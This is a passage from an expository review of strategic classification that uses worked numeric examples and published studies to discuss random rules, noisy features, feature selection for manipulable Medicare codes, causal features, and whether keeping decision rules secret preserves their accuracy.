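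Whether this is better depends on how much the spending matters. Braverman and Garg define a rule's *efficiency* as its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on manipulation, averaged over the whole population and expressed as a share of the value of acceptance. The threshold of 70 scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and the gradual rule scores 0.975, but a firm that cares only about its own errors would still choose the threshold. For a single feature, under mild assumptions about costs, they prove that at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to manipulate.

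A firm is tempted to abandon a random rule once nobody manipulates, as in the hiring example. The law may also require the same decision for applicants with the same features. When several colleges admit students, a student's chance of getting in somewhere depends on all of their rules, so the colleges would have to coordinate.

Applicants must also choose their features before they know how the lottery will turn out. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, study a decision maker who has to learn the best rule from one applicant after another. They cite a result by Ahmadi and colleagues that hiding a randomly drawn rule from applicants can be harmful in this setting, because the number of errors beyond those of the best fixed rule may then grow in proportion to the number of applicants. If the decision maker instead shows each applicant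 the drawn rule before she responds, the number of extra errors can grow more slowly. Randomness here protects the decision maker from a worst-case sequence of applicants during learning, but doesn't discourage manipulation.

### Adding noise to the feature

Braverman and Garg suggest noisy features as a way around the commitment problem. Suppose the employer in their two-value example sees only a measurement of an applicant's true value. The measurement is always 2 for someone with a true value of 2, and is equally likely to be 1 or 2 for someone with a true value of 1. The employer accepts everyone who measures 2. An unqualified applicant already has a 50 percent chance of being accepted, so raising her true value isn't worthwhile, and accuracy is again 75 percent. The employer has no reason to depart from this fixed rule, because no other rule would make better use of the data it sees.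 A regulator could bring this about by limiting the information employers get.

Noise can also reduce unfairness between groups. Braverman and Garg model two groups with the same qualifications but different manipulation costs. As long as the costs are not too far apart, the most accurate single threshold makes more errors in the smaller group, because the larger group has more effect on overall accuracy. This holds whether the smaller group's costs are higher or lower. With enough noise, nobody finds manipulation worthwhile, and the rule is equally accurate for both groups. In some cases, the noise also raises overall accuracy.

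This requires noise that applicants can't get around. A student who can take a noisy test many times and submit only her best score may gain from the noise.

Random scores don't help in Ball's model. The lender chooses a decision on a continuous scale, such as an interest rate, so the scoring company can already weaken the incentive to manipulate by changing the weights. Borrowers respond only to the average score they expect, so adding noise without changing that average makes decisions less accurate without changing borrowers' behaviour. Random weights might still discourage manipulation by borrowers who dislike risk, but the model doesn't include such borrowers.

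## Which features should be dropped, and is it enough to keep the causal ones?

Many organisations drop manipulable features from a rule rather than just giving them less weight. Medicare dropped two conditions from its payment formula, and Kronick and colleagues have proposed dropping ten groups of diagnoses. Kaur and colleagues find that whether a feature should be dropped depends on its predictive value, the other features in the rule and the method of setting the weights, as well as on how easily it can be manipulated.

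### An error that one number could cancel

In their model, a decision maker publishes the prediction $\theta^\top x + b$, where $\theta$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant, the intercept. An organisation such as an insurer can change a person's recorded features by $a$, at a cost of $\frac{1}{2}a^\top H a$. The matrix $H$ describes how expensive each feature is to change and whether changing one makes another cheaper. The organisation continues until a further change would cost more than it adds to the prediction, which happens at

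$$a = H^{-1}\theta.$$

This response doesn't depend on $x$, so everyone's features shift by the same amount and every prediction rises by $\theta^\top H^{-1}\theta$. Let $\theta^*$ be the best-fitting weights without manipulation and $\Sigma$ the matrix of the features' variances and covariances. The average squared error is then

$$(\theta-\theta^*)^\top \Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^*) + \big(b + \theta^\top H^{-1}\theta\big)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

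The first term is the error added by departing from the best-fitting weights, the second is the error added by overrating everybody, and $\sigma^2$ is the error that would remain without either.

Because manipulation shifts everyone's prediction by the same amount, a decision maker who knows $H$ can keep the weights $\theta^*$, set the intercept to $b = -\theta^{*\top}H^{-1}\theta^*$, and predict as well as if nobody had manipulated anything. The losses in this model arise only because the decision maker doesn't correct the intercept, whereas those in Frankel and Kartik's model arise because people differ in gaming ability. Kaur and colleagues don't adjust the intercept because they want to know what agencies can achieve with the tools they already use, choosing the features and shrinking the weights.

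Suppose a single feature has a variance of 1 and a best-fitting weight of 1, and organisations raise it by 2 units for each unit of weight. The errors below leave out $\sigma^2$.

| Weight | Error without a corrected intercept | Error with a corrected intercept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the decision maker knows the costs. In one of Kaur and colleagues' examples, the response to each unit of weight could be between 0.5 and 2.5 units. A decision maker who keeps the full weight and corrects for the midpoint has a worst-case error of 1. Halving the weight without any correction reduces this to 0.64, because a smaller weight leads to a smaller response, with less uncertainty about its size.

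Doing both lowers the worst-case error further. With the best intercept for each weight, that error is $(1-\theta)^2 + \theta^4$, the same formula as in the scholarship example with $k=1$, so the best weight is again 0.59, with an error of 0.289. A decision maker who doesn't know how strongly everyone will respond should reduce the weight just as much as one who knows that people respond differently.

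### When dropping a feature pays

The table shows why an agency can't choose the features first and shrink the weights afterwards. Dropping the feature gives an error of 1, while keeping it at full weight gives an error of 4, so an agency that considers only those two options should drop it, even though it should keep the feature if it can shrink the weight.

In this one-feature example, some small weight always beats zero. A small weight adds useful information, while the error from overrating people grows with the fourth power of the weight and is negligible at first. But the gain may be tiny. If the feature were fifty times as easy to manipulate, the best weight would be about 0.04 and the error would be 0.95, compared with 1 at zero weight. An agency could reasonably drop the feature to keep its formula simpler.

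Kaur and colleagues assume the agency shrinks its weights with ridge regression, a standard method that penalises the sum of the squared weights. The penalty is equally strong for all features, which works best if they are about equally easy to manipulate. Suppose two uncorrelated features each have variance 1 and a best-fitting weight of 1. The table gives the error at the best penalty.

| Response to each unit of weight | Error with both features | Error with one feature (the harder one, if they differ) |
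|---|---|---|
| 2 for both features | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| 4 for one feature, 0 for the other | 1.08 | 1.00 |

When both features are equally manipulable, the agency should keep both and shrink their weights to about a third. When only one is manipulable, the agency should drop it, because a penalty strong enough for that feature also shrinks the weight on the other, which nobody can change. If the agency could set the two weights separately, it would keep both features and have an error of only 0.62. When an agency has to keep certain features, perhaps for legal reasons, Kaur and colleagues suggest using audits or stricter reporting rules to make the most easily manipulated ones about as hard to manipulate as the rest.

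An agency can also drop a manipulable feature if another that is harder to manipulate carries nearly the same information. In another of their examples, two features have a correlation of 0.98, and a rule fitted to unmanipulated data puts all its weight on the first. Each unit of weight shifts the first feature by somewhere between 0.5 and 2.5 units, and the second by 0.5. Keeping both, with a moderate penalty, gives a worst-case error of 0.24. Dropping the first and putting a weight of 0.78 on the second reduces it to 0.17.

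With a weight of 0.98 and a corrected intercept, the error would be only 0.04, because the agency knows exactly how the second feature responds. If the agency had kept the features with the largest weights in the old data, it would have dropped the wrong one.

### A test on simulated health payments

Kaur and colleagues tried their method on Medicare Advantage. They simulated 5,000 patients from a survey in which people reported their own health conditions, so insurers' coding had no influence on the data. Only 30 of the 115 conditions in the payment formula occurred among these patients. The researchers treated the official weights as the true link between each condition and the cost of care. They set how easily insurers could exaggerate each condition using Kronick and colleagues' figures on how much each group of diagnoses contributes to the coding difference. An algorithm then searched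 for the set of conditions and the penalty that gave the smallest error after insurers responded.

The best rule used 20 conditions, and a rule with 25 did almost as well. The 25-condition rule had about 40 percent less error than a ridge regression on all 30 conditions. It also beat a rule that left out Kronick and colleagues' ten groups, and rules that chose conditions only by predictive value or only by difficulty of manipulation. Six of the 30 conditions belonged to those groups, and the 25-condition rule kept all six.

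That last result depends partly on how easy the researchers assumed these six conditions are to manipulate. They cut the extra ease of manipulation to a quarter of what their calibration implied, because they feared that extreme values would automatically favour dropping the conditions. The simulation also assumes that all insurers respond identically, though real insurers differ widely in how much they inflate scores. None of the rules corrects the intercept, though Medicare cuts all Medicare Advantage scores by a fixed percentage. The case study is good evidence that agencies should choose the features and the penalty together, but weak evidence for keeping any particular diagnosis.

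### What happens when people change a cause

Another common piece of advice is to use only causal features. If people can raise their scores only by changing something that affects the outcome, the predictions should stay accurate. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, analyse this advice with a small causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects:

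$$X_c \rightarrow Y \leftarrow U \rightarrow X_s.$$

Here $X_c$ stands for the causal features, $Y$ for the outcome, $U$ for a cause that the decision maker can't observe, and $X_s$ for the correlational features. In the loan example, income affects repayment, while education may predict repayment only because both reflect socioeconomic status. Education would still help the lender because it carries information about status that income lacks, and a lender who uses only causal features gives up that information.

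*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) shows how the data change in each case. If a rule uses only correlational features, the relationship between features and outcomes changes, as in the hiring example. If it uses only causal features, and those features are independent of the hidden causes, the relationship stays the same. Only the number of people with each value changes, which statisticians call *covariate shift*.

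The independence condition is important. Suppose that 40 percent of people with a low income and no family wealth repay their loans. A high income and family wealth each raise the repayment rate by 20 percentage points, but the lender can't see family wealth.

| | Half of each income group has family wealth | 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners have it |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment among people with a high income | 70% | 76% |
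| Repayment among people with a low income | 50% | 44% |
| Repayment among low earners who raise their income | 70% | 64% |

In the second case, the lender expects 76 percent of the new high earners to repay, but only 64 percent do. These new earners have the income without the wealth that usually goes with it. Income does affect repayment here, but the old data overstate its effect. The same could easily happen in Góis and colleagues' loan example, since socioeconomic status probably affects income as well as education.

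People may also move to values that the old data don't cover. Horowitz and Rosenfeld simulated this with a spam dataset, in which they made one causal feature beneficial within its usual range and harmful beyond it. One method allowed for strategic responses but assumed that outcomes never change. It was 84 percent accurate and led 7.2 percent of users to turn a good outcome into a bad one. A method that estimated how features affect outcomes was 92 percent accurate.

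The more accurate method also used the correlational features. It estimated what their values had been before people changed them, because the original values give information about the hidden causes. Rules that used only causal features also improved as the researchers retrained them on new data, but much less.

### When a causal rule makes no errors

Góis and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, a rule that uses only causal features makes no errors once people have responded to it. Their proof applies to outcomes fully determined by the causal features and a hidden cause. Suppose that borrowers with family support repay if they earn at least 30,000 a year, while those without it repay only if they earn at least 40,000. The lender can't see who has support, so it can't tell who will repay among those earning between 30,000 and 40,000.

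If the lender requires an income of 40,000 and everyone is willing to raise theirs by up to 10,000, everyone in the ambiguous range moves up to 40,000, where they will repay with or without support. Those below 30,000 can't reach the threshold and would have defaulted. Every decision is then correct, and remains so if people are willing to do more, since someone who raises their income from 25,000 to 40,000 will also repay. The theorem requires that everyone is willing to cross the ambiguous range at its widest point, and that more of the causal feature never makes the outcome worse.

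A rule that also rewarded education would let some people qualify without becoming able to repay. In Góis and colleagues' simulations, the best rule put less weight on the correlational feature as people became willing to make larger changes, and eventually none. When people made larger changes than the decision maker expected, a rule that used this feature did badly, while the causal rule remained accurate.

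These conditions are hard to meet. If borrowers will raise their income by only 4,000, those with family support who earn between 30,000 and 36,000 miss out on loans they would have repaid. Even when the rule works perfectly, people with support have to earn more than they would need in order to repay. Góis and colleagues show that borrowers as a group can still gain from such a rule, but only if defaulting harms them enough to outweigh the extra effort and the lost loans.

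### Losing information or risking a large error

Most outcomes involve some chance, and the hidden cause may then matter at every value of the causal features. For this case, Góis and colleagues consider a rule fitted to data from before people responded, and split its avoidable error in two. *Incomplete information error* comes from what the features don't reveal about the hidden cause, and *transfer error* comes from relying on a relationship that no longer holds. A rule with only causal features has no transfer error, and its incomplete information error can't exceed the entropy of the hidden cause, a measure of how uncertain that cause is. A rule with all the features can have a smaller incomplete information error, but its transfer error has no upper limit.

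The error has no upper limit partly because it is measured by cross-entropy, which grows without bound as the probability a rule assigns to an event that happens approaches zero. If a lender only accepts or rejects people, its error rate can't exceed 100 percent. The result also assumes that the lender doesn't refit the rule after people respond.

Even if the causal rule's error has a limit, it can still be large. In the hiring example, a firm that ignored glasses would judge 60 percent of applicants correctly. A firm that considered them would do better as long as fewer than half of the people without glasses bought a pair. Restricting a rule to causal features is a kind of insurance, which makes most sense when manipulation could be widespread and the decision maker can't predict it.

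### Causes that people can fake

The advice also assumes that decision makers can observe the causes. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that decision makers usually see only an indicator, which people may be able to raise without changing the cause. Heart failure makes a patient's care more expensive, but Medicare sees a diagnosis code, which an insurer can add without the patient being any sicker. A formula restricted to the causes of medical spending would still include many of the diagnoses that insurers exaggerate most.

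Kleinberg and Raghavan work out when a rule can still get people to make the intended effort. In the classroom example, an hour of studying adds 3 points to both the test and the homework mark. Suppose an hour of cheating now adds 7 points to the test, and an hour of looking up answers adds 7 points to the homework. Half an hour of each adds 3.5 points to both marks, more than an hour of studying does, so no grading scheme that rewards higher marks can make students spend their time studying.

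With the earlier numbers, 5 points for cheating and 4 for looking up answers, students would need 36 minutes of cheating and 45 minutes of looking up answers to match an hour of studying. Studying raises both marks together in less time than the 81 minutes the other two take, so adding the marks rewards studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if some scheme that rewards higher marks can produce the intended effort, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

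Even a causal feature may be the wrong one to reward. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) give the example of heart disease in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*. Diet affects cholesterol and cholesterol affects the risk of disease, so both are causal, but a doctor may prefer that patients improve their diet rather than take medication with side effects. In their model, people consider the total effect of their effort on the score, including its effects through other features.

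Suppose, with invented numbers, that a health programme gives patients 1 point for each unit they improve their diet and 2 points for each unit they lower their cholesterol. If improving diet by one unit also lowers cholesterol by half a unit, it earns 2 points in total, 1 for diet and 1 for cholesterol. Lowering cholesterol by one unit with medication earns the same, so patients who find pills easier will take pills. Efthymiou and colleagues also find that people who are unsure about the rule or the causal links favour features with a large expected effect and little uncertainty, which may not be the features the programme is meant to improve.

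### Finding out what causes what

Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that reward improvement is at least as hard as discovering causes. Suppose a procedure could take any data, and any assumption about how hard features are to change, and either find a rule that makes people improve or correctly report that none exists. It could then test whether contributing to open-source projects raises programming skill, with skill as the outcome and people able to change only their contributions. The procedure would find a rule if contributing raises skill, and would report that none exists if skill leads people to contribute but contributing doesn't raise skill.

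The result therefore shows which variable causes the other. Observational data generally can't determine this, so no such procedure can work from those data alone, although experiments can provide the missing information. The proof assumes that people can change each cause in some way that raises the average value of the variable it affects.

Dropping every feature that might not be causal can also reduce accuracy. Horowitz and Rosenfeld deliberately labelled some causal features as correlational and vice versa. Accuracy fell slowly when their method kept using these features with the wrong labels, but quickly when it discarded them.

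### Learning causes from people's responses

Bechavod and colleagues argue that strategic behaviour can show which features matter. Suppose a university finds that students' school grades and the make of car their parents drive to visit day both predict success. If the university gives weight to cars, families will rent expensive ones. Their children will do no better at university, so the correlation will weaken, and the university will lower the weight when it refits the rule. If it gives weight to grades and applicants respond by learning more, they will do better at university, and grades will keep their weight.

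Refitting the rule on data that include manipulation can show which feature to drop, even when the old data cannot distinguish the features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every past student's grades and car received the same score, and that this score exactly matched the student's performance at university. A rule that averages the two scores then predicts perfectly, and so does a rule that uses only one. Now suppose a new student scores 6 on both features, then rents a better car and raises her car score to 8. The averaging rule predicts 7, but her performance is still 6. A regression that includes such students moves the weight from cars to grades.

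In Bechavod and colleagues' model, each person changes the one feature that raises their prediction most for the effort required, and the decision maker periodically refits the rule to all the data so far. Bechavod and colleagues prove that this recovers the true weight of every feature that enough people have changed. If the decision maker refits only a small, fixed number of times, the guaranteed error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving the error takes four times as many people.

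However, people may never change some of the features. In one example, the true weights are 1 and 2, but the first rule gives more weight to the first feature. Everyone changes only that feature, so the data contain no information about the second, and a common way of choosing among equally good fits sets the second weight to zero. Nobody then has any reason to change the second feature, so the decision maker never discovers that it matters twice as much as the first.

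Bechavod and colleagues' remedy is to put a large weight on untested features until people have changed them, which means judging some people by features that may turn out to be irrelevant. Horowitz and Rosenfeld use a milder version that encourages people to move towards feature values for which there is little data. In a simulation based on card fraud data, it raised accuracy from 86.6 to 87.8 percent.

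Faked features can also mislead a decision maker about causes. If borrowers forge their payslips, a lender that refits its rule will put less weight on reported income. That is sensible for prediction, but the lender would be wrong to conclude that actual income doesn't affect repayment.

Bechavod and colleagues' model also leaves out hidden causes like the one in Góis and colleagues' graph. If education reflects socioeconomic status, it can keep some weight no matter how often the lender refits the rule, because it still carries information about status. A lender that took this weight as proof that education helps people repay would reward applicants for a change that has no effect on repayment.

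## Does keeping the rule secret preserve its predictive power?

People who don't know which features a rule uses can't easily manipulate them, so many organisations keep their rules secret. Wang and colleagues cite the Fair Isaac Corporation, which keeps its exact FICO credit score formula secret to make it harder to game, and Google, which keeps changing its secret search ranking for the same reason.

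In the hiring example, secrecy protects the firm's whole profit of 10,000. If no applicant knows that the firm looks for glasses, nobody buys frames to get a job. Frames are cheap, but an applicant who doesn't know the rule has no reason to choose them over the many other cheap changes they could try, nearly all of which would make no difference.

The experiment in Nairobi supports this argument, because the standard formula predicted better when participants couldn't see it. But they had little time to work out a hidden formula, whereas a lender may use the same rule for years.

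A secret can also leak a little without losing all its value. Suppose a share $s$ of the applicants without glasses find out about the rule and buy frames, and that this share is the same for both ability groups. A firm that hires everyone with glasses then earns

$$10{,}000 - 20{,}000\,s.$$

It loses 2,000 if a tenth of them find out, and its whole profit if half of them do.

In *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016) measure how much accuracy a decision maker loses by disclosing a rule. Their *price of transparency* is the average squared error under a public rule divided by the average squared error under a secret one. In their model, the decision maker sorts people into a fixed number of groups by quality, and people distort their reports to move the decision maker's estimate in the direction they prefer.

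Suppose people's quality and their preferred distortions are uncorrelated and follow bell curves with the same variance. Manipulation then multiplies the prediction error by about 1.5 with two groups and 8.7 with eight. The second figure is so large mainly because sorting into eight groups leaves very little error when nobody manipulates. The error that manipulation adds is 18 percent of the variance in quality with two groups and 27 percent with eight.

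The price of transparency can't fall below 1 in this model, because Akyol and colleagues assume that nobody manipulates a secret rule and that people respond to a public one only by distorting their reports. Disclosure can help if people also respond by improving, or if they try to game the secret rule anyway.

### How a hidden advantage discourages education

Wang and colleagues study a firm that uses both a correlational feature and a causal one. The hiring example fits their model if applicants can also get a degree. A degree raises any worker's output by 25, half the wage of 50, and costs high-ability applicants less than low-ability ones. A low-ability worker with a degree still produces less than the wage, so the firm wants to hire only high-ability applicants.

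The model counts money in units of the wage, so the wage is $R = 1$, high ability adds $\alpha = 2$ to output and a degree adds $\beta = 0.5$. The share of applicants with high ability is $\theta = 0.4$. The number $\lambda = 0.8$ describes how well glasses predict ability: a share $\lambda$ of high-ability applicants wear them, and a share $1-\lambda$ of low-ability ones. The firm's payoff is its profit per applicant. If it hires on glasses alone, the payoff is

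$$\theta\lambda\alpha - \big[\theta\lambda + (1-\theta)(1-\lambda)\big]R = 0.64 - 0.44 = 0.20,$$

which is the familiar 10,000 divided by 1,000 applicants and a wage of 50.

Wang and colleagues assume that disclosure makes glasses useless as a predictor, because frames cost next to nothing and everyone buys them. They chose this assumption to see whether disclosure could still be worthwhile when gaming completely destroys the feature's predictive power.

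When the rule is secret, high-ability applicants don't know which hidden feature the firm uses, but they know that it favours people like them. If nobody else gets a degree, they already have an 80 percent chance of being hired. A degree that guaranteed a job would add only 20 percentage points, so they would pay at most 20 percent of the wage for it. Low-ability applicants start with a 20 percent chance, so they would pay up to 80 percent of the wage.

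After disclosure, glasses no longer help anyone, and the firm rejects everyone without a degree. If it hires everyone with a degree, the degree is worth the whole wage to both groups. The most that high-ability applicants will pay for a degree rises from 0.2 to 1, while the most that low-ability applicants will pay rises only from 0.8 to 1. Disclosure therefore increases the incentive to get a degree more for high-ability applicants, the people the firm wants to hire.

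### When disclosure pays

The result depends on what a degree costs each group. The table gives these costs as a share of the wage. A decision is correct if the firm hires a high-ability applicant or rejects a low-ability one.

| Cost to high ability | Cost to low ability | Who gets a degree, secret → disclosed | Firm's payoff, secret → disclosed | Correct decisions, secret → disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
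| Above 1 | Above 1 | Nobody → nobody | 0.20 → 0 | 80% → 60% |
| 0.2 to 1 | Above 1 | Nobody → high ability only | 0.20 → 0.60 | 80% → 100% |
| 0.2 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | Nobody → everyone | 0.20 → 0.30 | 80% → 40% |
| Below 0.2 | Below 0.2 | Everyone → everyone | 0.42 → 0.30 | 80% → 40% |
| Below 0.2 | Above 1 | High ability only → high ability only | 0.60 → 0.60 | 100% → 100% |

If a degree costs both groups more than the job is worth, disclosing the rule only removes information the firm had about applicants. The average applicant produces 0.8, less than the wage, so the firm hires nobody.

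Disclosure helps most if a degree is worth its cost to high-ability applicants but not to the others. Every high-ability applicant then gets one and no one else does, so the firm can tell the groups apart perfectly and earns $0.4 \times (2.5 - 1) = 0.60$. In the *Management Science* version of the paper, Wang and colleagues likewise say that disclosure can increase an algorithm's predictive power, and they present this as a challenge to firms' usual reason for secrecy.

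In the third row, the firm earns more although its predictions get worse. Everyone gets a degree and the firm hires everyone, losing half a wage on each of the 600 low-ability applicants. The payoff still rises to $0.4 \times 2.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5 - 1 = 0.30$, because the degrees make people more productive. A firm that looked only at its profit after disclosure could wrongly conclude that its rule had become more accurate.

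If degrees are easy to get for both groups, everyone gets one even when the rule is secret, and the firm hires only graduates who wear glasses. Its payoff is $0.32 \times 1.5 - 0.12 \times 0.5 = 0.42$. Disclosing the rule makes glasses uninformative and doesn't lead to any more degrees, so the payoff falls to 0.30.

The firm couldn't get the same benefits by quietly ignoring glasses, because applicants couldn't check whether it did. Once they had applied, it would have a strong incentive to use a feature that still predicted ability. Disclosure solves this commitment problem by making the feature useless for predicting ability. The firm lets all applicants manipulate the feature so that they have to compete on education, whereas the decision maker in Frankel and Kartik's model gives a feature less weight to reduce manipulation.

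### What applicants lose

Disclosure can leave applicants worse off, even though they learn more about the rule. Suppose a degree costs high-ability applicants 0.5 of a wage and low-ability applicants more than a full wage, as in the second row. Under secrecy, a high-ability applicant could expect 0.8 of a wage without spending anything. After disclosure, she is sure of a job but keeps 0.5 of the wage after paying for her degree. A low-ability applicant's expected gain falls from 0.2 to zero.

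Disclosure can leave both groups worse off even if the firm hires everyone, because each applicant needs the degree when the others have one. If a degree costs high-ability applicants 0.5 and low-ability applicants 0.9, their payoffs fall from 0.8 and 0.2 before disclosure to 0.5 and 0.1 after it.

Applicants gain from disclosure in the fourth row, where they were already paying for degrees and everyone now gets a job. This gain comes partly at the firm's expense. In the table, disclosure never makes both the firm and the applicants better off, and if degrees are too expensive for everyone, it harms both.

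### Why a better hidden feature can be worse for the firm

A hidden feature that predicts well gives high-ability applicants less reason to get a degree, so secrecy may not be most valuable when the feature predicts well.

Suppose a degree costs high-ability applicants 0.15 and low-ability applicants more than 1. With $\lambda = 0.8$, a degree adds up to 20 percentage points to a high-ability applicant's chance of a job, so she gets one even under secrecy, and the firm earns 0.60. With $\lambda = 0.9$, it adds only 10 points, so she does without. The firm now has to rely on glasses and earns

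$$0.36 \times 2 - 0.42 = 0.30.$$

The better predictor has halved the firm's payoff, and disclosure would bring it back to 0.60.

Greater predictive power can also strengthen the case for secrecy. In the third row of the table, raising $\lambda$ to 0.9 increases the payoff under secrecy from 0.20 to 0.30, matching the payoff under disclosure. A more predictive feature widens the range of costs at which disclosure changes who gets a degree, but it also increases how much the firm can lose.

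### How much depends on the assumptions

The large gain in the second row depends on Wang and colleagues' assumption that, under secrecy, applicants settle on an equilibrium without degrees. At the same costs, a secret rule has another equilibrium, in which the firm expects every high-ability applicant to have a degree and rejects anyone without one. High-ability applicants then have good reason to get a degree, and the firm earns 0.60 without disclosing anything. Wang and colleagues assume the equilibrium without degrees because both groups prefer it, but they also describe applicants as uncoordinated, so it isn't obvious how applicants would reach it. If a firm's successful applicants nearly all have degrees already, disclosure may change little.

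The model also assumes that applicants know how strongly the hidden feature favours them. Wang's (2024) dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Economics*, which includes a later version of the paper, relaxes this assumption. If high-ability applicants think $\lambda$ is 0.7 when it is 0.8, they will pay up to 0.3 for a degree under secrecy, so disclosure adds less. If they overestimate $\lambda$, they get fewer degrees under secrecy, and disclosure is worthwhile over a wider range of costs.

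The original paper assumes that applicants don't try to guess the hidden feature, because there are too many possibilities. This is less convincing if each change takes almost no effort, since an applicant could then make many. The dissertation offers another interpretation, in which everyone changes many features and $\lambda$ is the chance that a high-ability applicant hits the right one. The hidden feature then predicts ability because able people guess better. It would lose this power if a coaching company could sell the same guesses to everyone.

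Other changes to the model favour disclosure. If the correlational feature is expensive to change, the firm may be able to reveal it and keep using it. The firm can also gain by committing to its hiring probabilities when it publishes the rule. Suppose a degree costs low-ability applicants 0.9 of the wage. If the firm commits to hiring slightly fewer than 90 percent of graduates, a degree is no longer worthwhile for them, but it still is for high-ability applicants with lower costs. The firm earns almost 0.54, compared with 0.30 if it discloses the rule without this commitment, but applicants are worse off.

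The results also depend on applicants actually earning their degrees. If they could fake a degree as cheaply as they can buy frames, disclosure would make both features useless, and the firm's payoff would fall from 0.20 to zero. Firms may also have other reasons for secrecy. Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the research, *Firm Managers May Benefit from Transparency in Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2022), notes that the model leaves out privacy and competition.

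### Applicants who work out the rule for themselves

Wang and colleagues assume that a hidden feature stays hidden, but people can learn about a secret rule by comparing who gets accepted. The fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a Kenyan lender did this deliberately. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes a public project in Germany that collected people's credit data to reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company.

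In their model, each person sees the features of some other people and the decisions they received, and estimates the rule from these examples. She then changes her own features just enough to be accepted under her estimate. The firm uses a rule that allows for manipulation, but it assumes that everyone knows the rule exactly. Ghalme and colleagues define the *price of opacity* as

$$\text{error when people respond to their estimate} - \text{error when they respond to the true rule}.$$

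A positive price means that the firm would make fewer errors if it published the rule.

In the earlier threshold example, a small mistake by applicants can become a large one for the firm. If the true cut-off is 60 and applicants can add up to 10 points, the firm makes no errors with a public threshold of 70. Suppose instead that the firm keeps the threshold secret and applicants believe it is 69. Those who need to manipulate stop at 69 and fail, so the firm refuses all 100 qualified people with natural scores between 60 and 70.

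| Actual threshold | Threshold applicants believe in | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | None |
| 70 | 69 | 100 qualified people refused |
| 70 | 75 | 50 qualified people refused |
| 60 | 60 | 100 unqualified people hired |
| 60 | 59 | None |
| 60 | 65 | 50 unqualified people hired |

Only 10 of the 1,000 applicants have natural scores between 69 and 70, where the believed and true rules give different decisions. But the mistake affects ten times as many people, because applicants who manipulate their scores raise them only to the threshold they believe in. Aiming slightly higher would prevent some of these refusals, but applicants with natural scores near 60 can't add any more points.

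The lower half of the table shows that secrecy can help a firm that ignores manipulation. If such a firm sets its threshold at 60, it makes fewer errors when applicants think the threshold is higher or lower than it is. Ghalme and colleagues also find cases where the price of opacity is negative, and note that a naive firm with a secret rule can beat the best public rule. Their argument is therefore mainly against keeping a rule secret when it was designed for informed applicants, such as the threshold of 70, which works only if qualified people know they have to reach it.

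Hiding the rule makes it harder for a firm to predict how applicants will respond. If the firm could predict what they would believe about the rule, it could choose the rule accordingly. For example, if it knew they would always guess the threshold one point too low, it could keep the threshold at 60 and make no errors.

### How large the price of opacity might be

Ghalme and colleagues estimated how much accuracy is lost by keeping a rule secret, using 20,222 loan requests from the peer-to-peer lending site Prosper. They used six features, such as the amount requested and the length of the borrower's credit history. Without manipulation, a simple rule was 84 percent accurate. A rule designed to account for manipulation did almost as well when simulated borrowers knew it exactly. When borrowers had to learn it from a few examples, its accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower. The loss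 was still about 4 points when each borrower had 4,096 examples, far more than most would see.

The loan requests are real, but the manipulation is simulated, and the rule had to predict Prosper's own credit grade rather than whether borrowers repaid. The results show that a small misunderstanding of the rule can cause many errors, but they can't be used to estimate how much accuracy real lenders lose by keeping their rules secret.

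In this model, secrecy changes decisions only by causing the firm to reject people it would have accepted under the public rule. Some of these people are unqualified, so rejecting them helps the firm. But when borrowers saw only a few examples, the secret rule rejected about half of the qualified people whom the public rule would have accepted.

A borrower's friends can also affect how well she understands the rule. Ghalme and colleagues used Prosper's former social network to simulate borrowers who learned about the rule from their friends and friends of friends. One borrower would have got a loan with her original features, but because nearly all her contacts had been refused, she misjudged the rule, changed her features and was refused too. Another went to the trouble of changing her features, although she would have been accepted anyway.

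A secret rule can put whole groups at a disadvantage. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes research in which people learn a hidden rule from the scores of others like themselves, and decisions are unfair because the groups can see different information.

Unequal knowledge of the rule also creates variation that makes a feature less informative. Suppose, in Frankel and Kartik's linear model, that natural scores have a standard deviation of 10 and anyone who knows the rule adds 20 points. $R^2$ is 1 if nobody or everybody knows the rule, but 0.5 if a random half of people do, so for a feature like this, partial secrecy is worse than either complete secrecy or full disclosure.

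Changing the rule often can make it harder to learn, but people may still respond to old versions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Secrecy can then multiply the number of mistakes the decision maker must allow for by $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ describes how much weight people give to older rules. The factor is ten when $\gamma = 0.9$. This is a worst-case result, so secrecy may do much less harm in a typical case.

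### When gaming is a good reason for secrecy

The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that organisations exaggerate the danger of gaming when they refuse to disclose their rules. In their view, gaming is a good argument for secrecy only if a feature is loosely tied to what the decision maker wants to know, people can easily change it, and the changes would lead to wrong decisions.

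Many features don't meet all three conditions. Borrowers can't quickly lengthen their credit history, so a lender risks little by telling them it counts. If applicants respond to a published skill requirement by learning the skill, disclosure makes them better workers. The browser an applicant uses for an online test, by contrast, meets all three.

This favours deciding feature by feature what to disclose, instead of keeping the whole rule secret. An employer could tell applicants which skills it looks for and how much they count, while hiding the signals that are easy to fake. But Wang and colleagues' model suggests that if the hidden signals work well, the most able applicants have less reason to acquire the skills.
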